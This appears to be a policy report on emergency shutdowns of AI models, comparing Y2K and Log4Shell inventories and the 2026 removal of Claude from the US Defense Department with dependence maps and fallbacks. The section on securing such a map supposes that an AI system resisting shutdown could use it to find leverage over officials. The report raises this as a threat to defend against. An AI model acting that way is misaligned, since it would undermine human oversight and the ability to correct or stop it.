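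In a later review of its own work, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) called Log4j an "easy" case for getting companies to cooperate, because few of them were under investigation for their part in it. Some still declined to answer. A board asking AI companies about an incident they had caused would probably get less help. The Log4j review also didn't cover every sector. It had gaps in medical devices and internet-connected equipment, where embedded AI is especially hard to find.

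Israel's cyber agency told the Board that it had closed the flaw fairly quickly because it had staff dedicated to critical infrastructure organisations. It combined scans with data from internet providers and a database of how systems were set up. This is the agency's own account, but it suggests that a list of critical organisations made before an emergency can save time even if it doesn't include the affected software.

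### How much vulnerable Log4j remains

The Board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". Later figures suggest it was right. In early 2022 nearly half of all Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports that by 2025 the share had fallen to about 13%, or 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* gives the share as 9% in the United States, 28% in China and 29% in India.

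Downloads are a rough guide to what is installed. An automatic process may download the same old version every night, and a copy installed in 2019 and never touched since doesn't appear in the figures. Sonatype also sells tools for managing such components. Veracode, another security company, provides a better measure of installed copies, having scanned 38,278 applications containing Log4j in late 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Fifths of Log4j Apps Use Vulnerable Versions* reports that 2.8% of them, or about 1,070, were still exposed to Log4Shell. About another 35% had versions with other flaws. Organisations that never scan their software may well have done worse.

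Log4Shell was still among the ten most targeted flaws of 2025, according to Cisco Talos research cited in Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* (2026). The researchers warned that components like Log4j often sit inside applications where defenders may not know they exist.

A similar search began in November 2026 for a flaw in Java itself. Zorz (2026), in *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw*, reported the day after the fix came out that CISA was urging organisations to install it immediately, though nobody knew of a successful attack. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026) divides the search into four questions: whether Java is present and in which build, whether that build contains the faulty code, whether Java uses that code on the computer's processor, and whether outside data can reach it. The usual scanners cover only the first one or two, and people have to check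 the rest by hand. Searches for AI stall at much the same point, when someone has found a model file but nobody yet knows which service needs it.

### The year 2000 programme

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 2000, a pension program that subtracted a birth year of 40 from a current year of 00 would calculate the pensioner's age as minus 40. The Social Security Administration started work on the problem in 1989, but most of the federal effort came after GAO added it to its list of high-risk areas in February 1997.

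Agencies first listed their systems and decided which were mission-critical, meaning the agency could not do its main work without them. They then repaired, replaced or retired those systems and tested the results. OMB set a deadline of March 1999 for mission-critical systems, which left nine months to fix anything that went wrong.

Agencies' count of mission-critical systems kept changing, from about 7,600 in May 1997 to more than 8,500 later that year and about 6,400 in early 1999. They had found some new systems, retired or merged others, and decided that some weren't critical. Such changes can make progress look faster than it is. If an agency has 100 critical systems, 60 of them ready, and relabels 20 of the unready ones as non-critical without repairing anything, the share that is ready rises from 60% to 75%.

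Outside auditors found errors that the agencies had missed. In 1997 GAO pointed out that the Social Security Administration, widely seen as the best prepared agency, had left out the systems that state offices used to process disability claims. The Defense Department's inspector general estimated in 1998 that nearly three quarters of the critical systems the department had reported as ready lacked the required certification, though some of them may have been ready anyway.

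Embedded chips were the hardest part to survey. Lifts, infusion pumps and factory controllers contained chips whose programs their owners couldn't read, and some kept track of the date. Owners had to ask the manufacturers, and the government set up a shared collection of manufacturers' answers on medical equipment. Far fewer chips caused trouble than early estimates suggested, because most never used the year for anything important.

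In March 1999 OMB changed its approach. It named 42 "high-impact" programmes, including Medicare and air traffic control, and told agencies to join with the states, banks and contractors involved to make sure that each would work from end to end. A list of systems had not been enough, because a benefit payment could fail at a state office or a bank even if every federal computer was ready.

Agencies also wrote contingency plans for their main services in case the repairs failed. Power companies rehearsed running the grid with only part of their normal communications. Such exercises had their own risks. In June 1999, testers cut the power at a sewage plant in Los Angeles, a gate closed, and millions of gallons of raw sewage flowed into a park.

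The government spent more than $8 billion, and by the end of 1999 agencies reported that nearly all their critical systems were ready. The New Year brought few serious failures, though the Defense Department could not process images from some spy satellites for several hours. Some errors took longer to notice. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months, and more than 150 wrongly received low-risk results in a test for Down's syndrome.

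People have argued ever since about how much of the work was necessary. Italy and several other countries prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that many repairs could have waited until something broke. Defenders of the programme reply that these countries relied less on old custom software and benefited from updates that international vendors had already made. Both arguments have some force. Tests reproduced the date errors in payment and benefit systems, so those errors were real, but much of the money spent checking minor equipment probably prevented very little. Nobody can say exactly how much, because no country left its main systems unrepaired for comparison.

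### What carries over to AI

The table compares the two searches with what a planner would face if a government ordered an AI model to be shut down.

| | Year 2000 problem | Log4Shell | AI shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Several years | None | Perhaps minutes |
| Deadline | 1 January 2000 | Set by CISA, after attacks had begun | Set by the order |
| What to search for | Calculations with dates | A library with a known name and versions | At best, the name of a model or company |
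| How to confirm a problem | Set the clock forward | Check the version | Switch off the AI |
| What came first | Mission-critical systems, later whole public programmes | Systems that accept data from the internet | Functions with the fewest hours to harm |
| Remedy | Repair or replace | Patch | A fallback |

An AI emergency would be closer to Log4Shell in how little warning it gave. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Claude Fable 5, whereas the federal search for Log4j took weeks. The search would therefore have to happen in advance, as it did before 2000, but without a deadline that everyone knew about. The 2000 deadline helped managers get money and staff for a dull task. A government could set a weaker deadline by announcing a day on which large operators must run their critical functions without hosted models.

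The Log4j flaw was also easier to recognise than the year 2000 problem. CISA and its foreign partners could publish the exact range of Log4j versions that had the flaw, and the vulnerable feature was in a file with a fixed name. Dates were harder to find because programmers had stored them under whatever names they liked. AI is more like the dates, since one system may be a file on a chip and another a web request to a distant company. People searching for a single supplier's AI, as the Defense Department did for Claude in 2026, can at least look for known names.

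The year 2000 teams could test a computer without knowing anything about its code, by setting its clock to 31 December 1999 and letting it run past midnight. In the spring of 1999, hundreds of American securities firms went further and traded with one another on simulated dates. The equivalent for AI is a switch-off test, but a tester who didn't know about a model inside a pump controller would leave it running. The clock test would have worked on that controller because a wrong date would have affected it like any other computer.

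Unlike Log4j's developers, the developers of hosted models have customer accounts and could at least warn the companies that buy from them directly. To reach customers further down the chain, CISA could keep a public list of which products use which models, like its list for Log4j, and vendors could start filling it in before an emergency.

The order in which agencies searched in December 2021 would be less useful. CISA put systems that accepted data from the internet first because attackers were most likely to reach them. Using that order to prepare for a shutdown would put a public website's chatbot ahead of a forecasting model in a closed control room. OMB's list of 42 programmes is a better example because it began with services that people needed. The search for embedded chips also supports starting with services, since checking every device was expensive and found little. A similar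 check for AI might find more, because a manufacturer that puts a model in a controller usually intends the controller to use it.

The biggest difference is the remedy. Once a vendor had updated Log4j, its product did the same job as before, so an agency could fix the problem without knowing much about what the product was for. CISA accordingly had agencies report the vendor, the program, the version and the action taken, but not the service that relied on the program. An agency could also keep an essential product running with temporary protection if it had no update yet. An order to stop an AI model leaves no such choice. The model's work stops, and somebody has to know what that work was and who can do it instead.

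Here the contingency plans of 1999 are more useful than either inventory. Planners began with a service, such as paying pensions, and worked out how staff would continue it if the computers failed for any reason. A waterworks that had rehearsed losing all its automatic controls would be prepared to lose an AI model it didn't know it was using. Such plans are expensive to rehearse, so governments could probably require them only for the most urgent functions.

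## Removing Claude from the US Defense Department

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The federal AI inventory doesn't cover the department, so it had no public list of uses to start from. But it knew which supplier to search for, and it had about seven months to do the work.

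The removal followed a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for surveillance with AI. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses" and thought clearing individual cases with a supplier was unworkable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it also worried that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation.

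The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

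### The first questions and the order

The department began asking contractors about Claude on 25 February, two days before the ban. Axios' *Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic* reports that the department asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on the model, and planned to ask the other main contractors. Boeing's defence division replied that it had no active contracts with Anthropic. A company can check its own contracts quickly, but that doesn't show whether Claude is inside another vendor's product or on a subcontractor's computers.

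On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a ban covering military contractors, with six months to complete the change. He then formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Sources give different dates for the designation because it happened in stages. Hegseth made the determination on 3 March and Anthropic received notice by email on 4 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the appeals court's opinion. The department announced the designation on 5 March.

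Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, issued the detailed order on 6 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that she gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from key systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using them in their work for the department.

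Only Davies could grant an exemption. Applicants had to show that the work was mission-critical, that it directly supported national security operations and that no viable alternative existed. They also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. An application that met these requirements would have contained much of the information needed for a dependency record, including whether there was a fallback. The applications could therefore serve as a short list of the places where losing Claude would have done the most damage, though the list would leave out any uses that commanders didn't know about.

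### Replacing the uses that everyone knew about

The department didn't have to search for what was probably its most important use of Claude, which was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, a software platform that the military uses to analyse intelligence and identify targets. By 4 March, Reuters was already reporting that Palantir would have to replace Claude in Maven and rebuild parts of the software (CNA, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). Maven also contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The following months were spent replacing Claude in Maven.

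Small companies that used Claude directly and knew where they used it could stop quickly. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days, ten defence companies backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and were looking for another service.

Replacing Claude on classified systems was harder. Before the ban, an official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran. Tech Times' *The Pentagon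 Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

Reuters interviews published by Military Times help explain the delay. Staff had built AI agents with Claude to sift through large amounts of data, and would lose them in the move to another supplier. Some delayed the change because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. An IT contractor complained that xAI's model, Grok, often gave different answers to the same question. Staff were now doing some of Claude's work by hand in Excel, according to one official, but they had probably not rehearsed this fallback.

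Any replacement also needed approval for military networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaced an existing one. The department says it finished the whole removal in about seven months. It may have shortened the process, or benefited from approvals that the other models already had. It may also have met the deadline by removing Claude from some of the slower systems without replacing it.

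The change could also affect companies that used Claude only for paperwork. The department requires many contractors to hold a cybersecurity certificate. JD Supra's *Don’t Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* argues that AI had made the necessary documents affordable for small firms, and that some could no longer justify the cost without it. The article gives no figures, but if it is right, the department could eventually lose a parts supplier because that supplier lost an office chatbot. Few people applying the removal test to a chatbot would think of that effect.

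### Passing the order down

The department first had to find out which contractors further down the chain used Claude, and its deadline kept moving while it did so. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies' 180 days on 2 September. On 2 April, Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported. The new memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, possibly because a judge had blocked one of the two legal designations a week before.

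The dates that Breaking Defense reports show how the order reached contractors of the Air Force Research Laboratory.

| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From Davies' second memo to the Air Force's own order | 2 April to 21 May | 49 |
| From the Air Force's order to the laboratory's notice to contractors | 21 May to 9 July | 49 |
| Time for contractors to search and report | 9 July to 1 August | 23 |
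| Time for contractors to remove what they found | 1 August to 1 September | 31 |

Officials spent 98 of the 152 days passing the order down, more than four times as long as contractors had for the search. Some contractors had heard from the laboratory earlier, so their searches may have started sooner. The last two rows are deadlines, so the actual searches may have taken more or less time. Still, a government preparing for an AI emergency could probably save more time by deciding in advance who will contact whom than by buying better scanners.

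### Why contractors struggled to certify absence

The department wanted contractors to confirm in writing that they didn't use Anthropic's products, and by July contractors were receiving these requests. The law firm Mayer Brown collected examples in *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). Agencies, and even offices within the same agency, sent different questions with different deadlines. One form asked contractors to tick "does" or "does not" to show whether they used Anthropic's products, but it was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either.

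Some main contractors also sent subcontractors their own long questionnaires, asking whether any product they delivered was "powered by or integrated with" Anthropic's technology, whether their suppliers used it, and how soon they could remove it. A company that supplied several main contractors could receive several different forms in one week.

The forms also required more certainty than most companies could honestly offer. As Mayer Brown explains, the standard contract clauses require a "reasonable inquiry" and a report within three business days if the contractor finds a banned product. But some main contractors let their subcontractors choose only between certifying that they had fully audited their own systems and their suppliers and verified that Claude was absent, or declaring that they had found Claude and attaching a plan to remove it. Neither option fit a company that had searched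 carefully and found nothing but couldn't inspect its suppliers' software.

Suppose a small firm makes antenna parts for a main contractor and has never bought anything from Anthropic. Its staff use Microsoft's Copilot, which may be calling Anthropic's models. Its accountant uses a document service that rents a model from an unnamed vendor, and a subcontractor programs its milling machines with an AI assistant. The firm can check the Copilot setting in a few minutes. It can ask the accountant and the subcontractor, but they would have to ask their own vendors. To prove that Claude isn't used anywhere in the chain, the firm needs a correct answer from every company in it.

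A wrong answer could also have legal consequences, because many questionnaires cited the law against false statements to the government. Mayer Brown advised contractors to describe what they had checked, for which contracts, and what they had assumed. This is more useful to an emergency planner than a simple "no", because the planner can see what hasn't been checked. Future forms could offer "not found" as a third choice, followed by a list of the systems and suppliers checked.

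The district court noted that some contractors supplied products that they had created with Anthropic's technology "to various degrees". A product containing code that Claude wrote may run without Claude. It is unclear whether "powered by or integrated with" covers such a product, or whether the Air Force laboratory's order to remove all "products and services provided by Anthropic" does. A contractor who read the order broadly would have had to find the code that Claude wrote, and ordinary code doesn't reliably show who or what wrote it.

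An emergency planner could mostly ignore this code, because it is a build-time dependence. The exception is software like Maven, where people used Claude Code to build prompts and workflows for a model that ran continuously. Prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another, so somebody has to retest them after the model is replaced.

### The claims of completion

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the department's technology, told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) makes clear that he meant classified systems, so the figure leaves out the contractors' own computers. It is also unclear whether the 90% refers to systems, users or individual tasks.

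Such a percentage can cover only the uses on the department's list. If the list had 100 uses and staff had moved 90 of them, the department could report 90% progress in good faith. But if there were another 50 uses that nobody had found, the true figure would be 60%.

On 5 October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Six days later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department was by then using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as freely downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

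Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and gathering intelligence the week before the October announcement. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 summarises their accounts in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. BBC sources also described Claude as part of Maven, and Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said it had been hard to remove quickly because it was so deeply integrated there.

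These accounts may be partly compatible. TVN24's summary doesn't date the remark about Maven, so the late use of Claude could have been outside Maven, in the 10% that Michael said was left. Sankar also said that people who build AI applications choose which model to use. Palantir might therefore have made other models available months earlier and called that a transition, while some users kept choosing Claude. If Maven logs each call to a model, the date of the last call to Claude would show when Maven stopped using it. Until the department publishes such evidence, Michael's version is unconfirmed, and the BBC's anonymous sources are a good reason to doubt it.

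No one has shown publicly that the removal is complete. The spokesperson's statement covers the department but not its thousands of contractors, and reports of the announcement mention no independent audit. Sankar's claim that the removal had no operational impact is equally hard to check, and his company makes Maven. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred the new ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. None of these officials or companies has published measurements of the work before and after the removal, so a modest loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

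One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours' work on government systems. But the official blamed the lack of features such as agents in the department's unclassified AI platform, so this is weak evidence that Claude itself was better than its replacements.

### How an emergency would differ

Several things made this removal easier than an emergency shutdown would be. The department had to find only one supplier's products, so contractors could search invoices, settings and network logs for a few known names. An order to stop all advanced AI would cover products that nobody had thought to list. The department also had 220 days between the ban and the October announcement, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June. Claude kept working during that time, and sources told CBS News that the military was using it in the war on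 Iran after the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The most important difference may be that other AI companies were available to take over. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. Even if he exaggerates greatly, the military could not have kept up the same pace by hand. A planner can therefore learn from the switch to ChatGPT how much the department depended on Claude, but very little about how much it depends on AI.

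In other ways the removal was harder than an emergency shutdown would be. Contractors had to look for every use of Claude, including those whose loss would harm nobody, while an emergency planner needs to find only those whose loss would cause harm within hours or days. People also had reasons to delay the removal, whereas in an emergency the model would stop whether or not they cooperated. One federal agency's chief information officer told Reuters that the agency would remove Claude slowly, betting on a settlement, and some contractors considered how to make it easy to bring Claude back.

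Continued service also made the search harder, because a forgotten script that called Claude would keep working and nobody would have a reason to report it. A sudden shutdown would expose that script at once, but perhaps when it was most needed. The department could have got some of the same information more safely by blocking Claude for an hour on a quiet day, starting with systems that had a tested fallback, and seeing who called the help desk.

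The case also shows that copies of a model on military networks can be difficult to shut down. The department reached the government version of Claude through other companies' platforms. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into its model once a customer has deployed it in a national security system, and that the company can't directly see how the department uses the model. An emergency order addressed to Anthropic presumably wouldn't stop those copies. The government would have to contact the companies that run the platforms, or its own administrators, and a planner would know whom to contact only if somebody had recorded where each copy runs.

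## Whether a national map would stay accurate, secure and useful

A government could ask every large operator of a critical function to record where its AI runs and what relies on it, then combine the answers into a national map. The case for doing so rests on four claims: that officials could keep the map current, that they could keep it from attackers, that people would use it in a crisis, and that it would do more good than putting the same effort into fallbacks. The United States has kept national lists of critical infrastructure for more than 20 years, and that experience provides some evidence on each claim.

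### How fast the records would go wrong

If 3% of the map's correct entries became wrong each month, 69% of them would still be right after a year (0.97¹²) and only half after 23 months. If officials corrected the whole map every January, it would be 84% right on average over the year, but only about 70% right if an emergency happened in December.

The 3% is an illustration, because no published study seems to have measured how often infrastructure operators change AI suppliers or models. The rate probably varies widely between the fields of a record. In many companies, a list of Copilot's models made in December 2025 was out of date within weeks, when Microsoft switched on Anthropic's models. A pump controller may keep the same model for 20 years while the staff who know how to work without it retire.

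Whether a change matters also depends on which models an order covers. If a hospital's vendor switches from Claude to ChatGPT, the old record would mislead a planner preparing an order against Anthropic, but not one preparing to stop all hosted models. A map that recorded only whether each function needs a hosted model would therefore stay accurate longer, but it wouldn't help with an order against particular models, like the one in June 2026.

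Supporters of a map can reply that operators and suppliers should report changes as they happen. If 3% of entries change each month and everyone reports within five days, only about 0.5% are wrong at any time. But if one change in five goes unreported, about 7% of entries are wrong after a year. Changes by vendors are easier to handle. A vendor that replaces its model can make a thousand utilities' entries wrong at once, but one update corrects them all if they point to the vendor's bill of materials.

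People also need a reason to report. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (March 2022) reviewed the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, a classified list of assets whose loss would have national or regional consequences. CISA normally asks the 56 states and territories for updates every year. No more than 14 responded in any year from 2017 to 2021, and 31 never did, although they had a financial incentive to respond. The Federal Emergency Management Agency counts listed assets when it calculates security grants.

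That incentive gave states more reason to add assets than to correct entries. CISA officials told GAO that states often nominated borderline assets, and that CISA staff had found assets no longer in operation that state officials had not identified. Money could also distort an AI map. Operators might exaggerate their dependence on AI if doing so brought grants for fallbacks, or understate it if they had to pay for the fallbacks themselves.

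### A list of what fails is a list of targets

A map showing which waterworks cannot run without a particular AI model would help anyone who wanted to cut off the water supply. In a loss-of-control emergency, an AI system trying to avoid a shutdown might also use the map to find the services whose dependence on AI would make officials most reluctant to shut it down. That is a good reason to keep the map off any network such a system could reach.

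The United States already has a scheme called Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) for sensitive records of this kind. CISA's *PCII Program Overview* (2024) traces it to a 2002 law meant to encourage companies to share such information voluntarily. The original proposal exempted only information about vulnerabilities from public disclosure, but a House committee expanded the exemption to a much broader category of infrastructure information (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The government may not release PCII in response to freedom-of-information requests, disclose it in civil lawsuits or use it for regulation. According to a DHS fact sheet, only government employees and contractors who have taken the training and need the information may use it, and only for homeland security.

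These protections make companies more willing to share information, but they limit how it can be used. If a utility's submission showed that its alarm had no fallback, a regulator could not use that submission to order the utility to add one. The rules also seem to exclude people outside government who would need the map in a shutdown, such as an AI developer deciding which customers to warn first, or a hospital checking whether its water supplier relies on the same model. A compulsory register would need its own legal protection, because PCII covers only voluntary submissions. Laws against disclosure also would not stop a hacker from copying the database.

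Operators could instead keep their own records and answer questions in an emergency. Suppose each of 1,000 operators has a 5% chance of having its records stolen in a given year, while a central database holding all their records has a 1% chance. On average, the records of about 50 operators would be stolen each year if they were stored separately and ten if they were stored centrally, but a theft from the central database would expose all 1,000 operators at once.

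A map split among operators therefore leaks more often, but each leak does less damage. The operators' copies may also be less secure than the government's. Collins (2026), in *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, reports CISA's warning that foreign state hackers have already gained access to infrastructure systems. PCII's legal protections would not help, because they apply only to the government's copy, according to DHS's *How to Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) For PCII Protection*.

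The bigger drawback of splitting the map among operators is that this hides common-cause failures from the government as well as from attackers. Nobody would see, for example, that a thousand utilities rely on one sub-supplier. A reasonable compromise would be a central index of which products each operator uses and which models those products need. Operators would keep the details of their fallbacks and of how long an outage would take to cause harm. Someone who stole the index would learn who uses a model, but not who couldn't function without it. Planners would still have to call the operators for those details, so the operators would need to have them ready.

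### Whether anyone would use it

Few of the advisers and agencies GAO interviewed used CISA's priority list. Three of 12 regional advisers and one of six state agencies used it to a limited degree, and none of the four agencies responsible for sectors used it. One adviser had two weeks to check dozens of assets and called the estimates of what losing them would do "a total guess". CISA replied that regional staff only had to confirm that the assets were operating under similar conditions, so those staff were not checking the estimates.

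The list also left out dependencies. Water officials told GAO that it was no use to them before a major hurricane in 2017, because it could include a big hospital but leave out the water system, even though the hospital would have to evacuate without water. They generally ignored the list after that. But CISA staff did use it when hurricanes approached, to identify assets in the storm's path and then monitor them. They could do this because the list included locations. Similarly, a planner could find out which services use a particular AI model only if the map named the models.

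GAO heard of another flaw that would matter even more for AI. Assets qualified for the list based on how much damage the loss of each one would cause. CISA officials said that a single large transformer might not qualify, even though an attack on many transformers with the same weakness could black out a region. A thousand utilities using the same alarm would present the same problem. CISA has since added cyberattacks to the scenarios that states can use to nominate assets, but it decided to keep its damage thresholds. Those thresholds are not public, so it is hard to tell whether a widely shared AI product could now qualify.

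ARI wants the president to designate AI as a critical sector, and says that AI lacks asset mapping because it has no such designation. But the priority list covered sectors that had already been designated, so designation alone probably wouldn't produce a map that people used.

CISA's list of 55 National Critical Functions starts from services. Most of the 25 officials and industry representatives GAO asked about the list were not involved with it, had not heard of it or were unsure of its goals. Two advisers complained that it did not rank the functions, which made them all equally critical. But CISA used the list when a cyberattack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021. Its analysts worked out that a longer stoppage would fill storage tanks on the Gulf Coast, forcing refineries to slow down, while reserves on the East Coast ran low. An AI shutdown would call for the same kind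 of analysis, and the analysts could do it even if few local officials had heard of the list.

### What has happened to this work since

CISA has satisfied five of GAO's six recommendations, according to GAO's online record. The remaining recommendation is for CISA to write down the goals of the functions framework. CISA planned to do this alongside a national risk plan due by the end of April 2025. According to GAO's record of another review, CISA reported that month that work under the presidential memorandum behind the plan was on hold, and it did not expect new guidance until June 2026.

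CISA's National Risk Management Center, which developed the framework, has faced two proposals for deep cuts. eSecurity Planet's *Trump's 2026 Budget Guts CISA* reports that the first was for a 73% cut. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House's 2027 request would remove most of the budget of the centre that models how failures spread between sectors, and more than half the budget of another team that analyses infrastructure risks. The request also includes $5 million for a National Risk Register, a new list of infrastructure risks. Congress decides what CISA actually gets.

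CISA lost about a third of its workforce in the first year of the second Trump administration (MeriTalk, *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*), though by September 2026 it had made at least 250 tentative job offers. An industry source told Axios that companies now found it harder to know whom to share information with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). In 2025 DHS abolished the advisory council that gave companies a legal framework for such sharing (Federal News Network, *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts*, 2026). CISA set up a successor in July 2026, initially for two years (Edwards, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, 2026).

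CISA's new strategy, released on 26 October, could help or hinder a map of AI dependence. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that the agency will concentrate on infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm, which is where a planner would want to start. But it will also give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches". Preparing for a shutdown ordered by the government might fall into that category, because such a shutdown is not an enemy attack.

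### The case for fallbacks without a map

The alternative is to assume that every critical function depends on AI somewhere, and to make operators prove that they can manage without it. Governments already recommend something close to this as a defence against cyberattacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) urges infrastructure operators to be able to cut their vital control systems off from all other networks for three months and still maintain critical services. CISA launched a programme of the same name in May 2026. It tells operators to assume that in a conflict their vendors, internet and telecoms "will be unreliable", Cybersecurity Dive reports.

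A waterworks that can run in isolation for three months can also run without any hosted AI model, including models its operators don't know it uses. This preparation goes out of date more slowly than a map because it still works if a vendor switches models. It also doesn't require a central list that someone could steal. The same preparation helps in storms and cyberattacks, so the money spent on it isn't wasted if nobody ever orders an AI shutdown.

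However, isolation would not test every use of AI. The invented utility's demand forecast runs on a server in the control room and would keep working, so the utility would have to switch it off separately. Isolation is also much harder than losing one model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts that operators may struggle at first, and that staff will probably have to do by hand any automated work that crosses the boundary. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* points out that the American programme is voluntary. The small utilities with the greatest need for it may therefore benefit least.

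No government can pay for every fallback at once, so officials have to decide which to build first. Suppose there are 1,000 utilities and 10,000 days of staff time. Building and rehearsing a fallback takes 50 days. A survey takes two days per utility and correctly identifies 70% of those that need a fallback, with few false alarms. Without the survey, officials choose utilities at random.

| | Without a survey | With a survey |
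|---|---|---|
| Days spent on the survey | 0 | 2,000 |
| Fallbacks built | 200 | 160 |
| Fallbacks that meet a need, if 150 utilities need one | 30 | About 105 |
| Fallbacks that meet a need, if 800 utilities need one | 160 | 160 |

The survey more than triples the benefit when few utilities need help, and adds nothing when 80% of them do. Assuming that dependence is everywhere therefore makes sense only if that is nearly true. The 2024 workshop report by Crichton and colleagues found that AI's role in controlling physical equipment was still fairly limited, which suggests that a survey would be worth its cost for now. A survey will become less worthwhile as more operators rely on AI.

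Officials could start with the utilities that serve the most people, without knowing anything about AI. Advocates of fallbacks could reasonably argue that this is enough of a map, and it resembles the first steps in the Australian guidance, which are to list control systems and their dependencies and decide which ones are vital. But ranking by size would put a thousand small utilities that use the same alarm near the bottom. RAND's *Identifying and Prioritizing Systemically Important Entities* (2023) proposes that CISA rank organisations by how connected they are as well as by size. For AI, that requires knowing which products and models they share, and a few large developers and vendors could supply much of that information. The Institute for Security and Technology's volunteers are promoting drills and also plan an inventory of the suppliers on which the most important functions depend.

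A government that relies on fallbacks alone also can't estimate how much harm a particular shutdown would do, and its decision to order one may depend on that. Drills could supply part of the estimate if operators reported the results.
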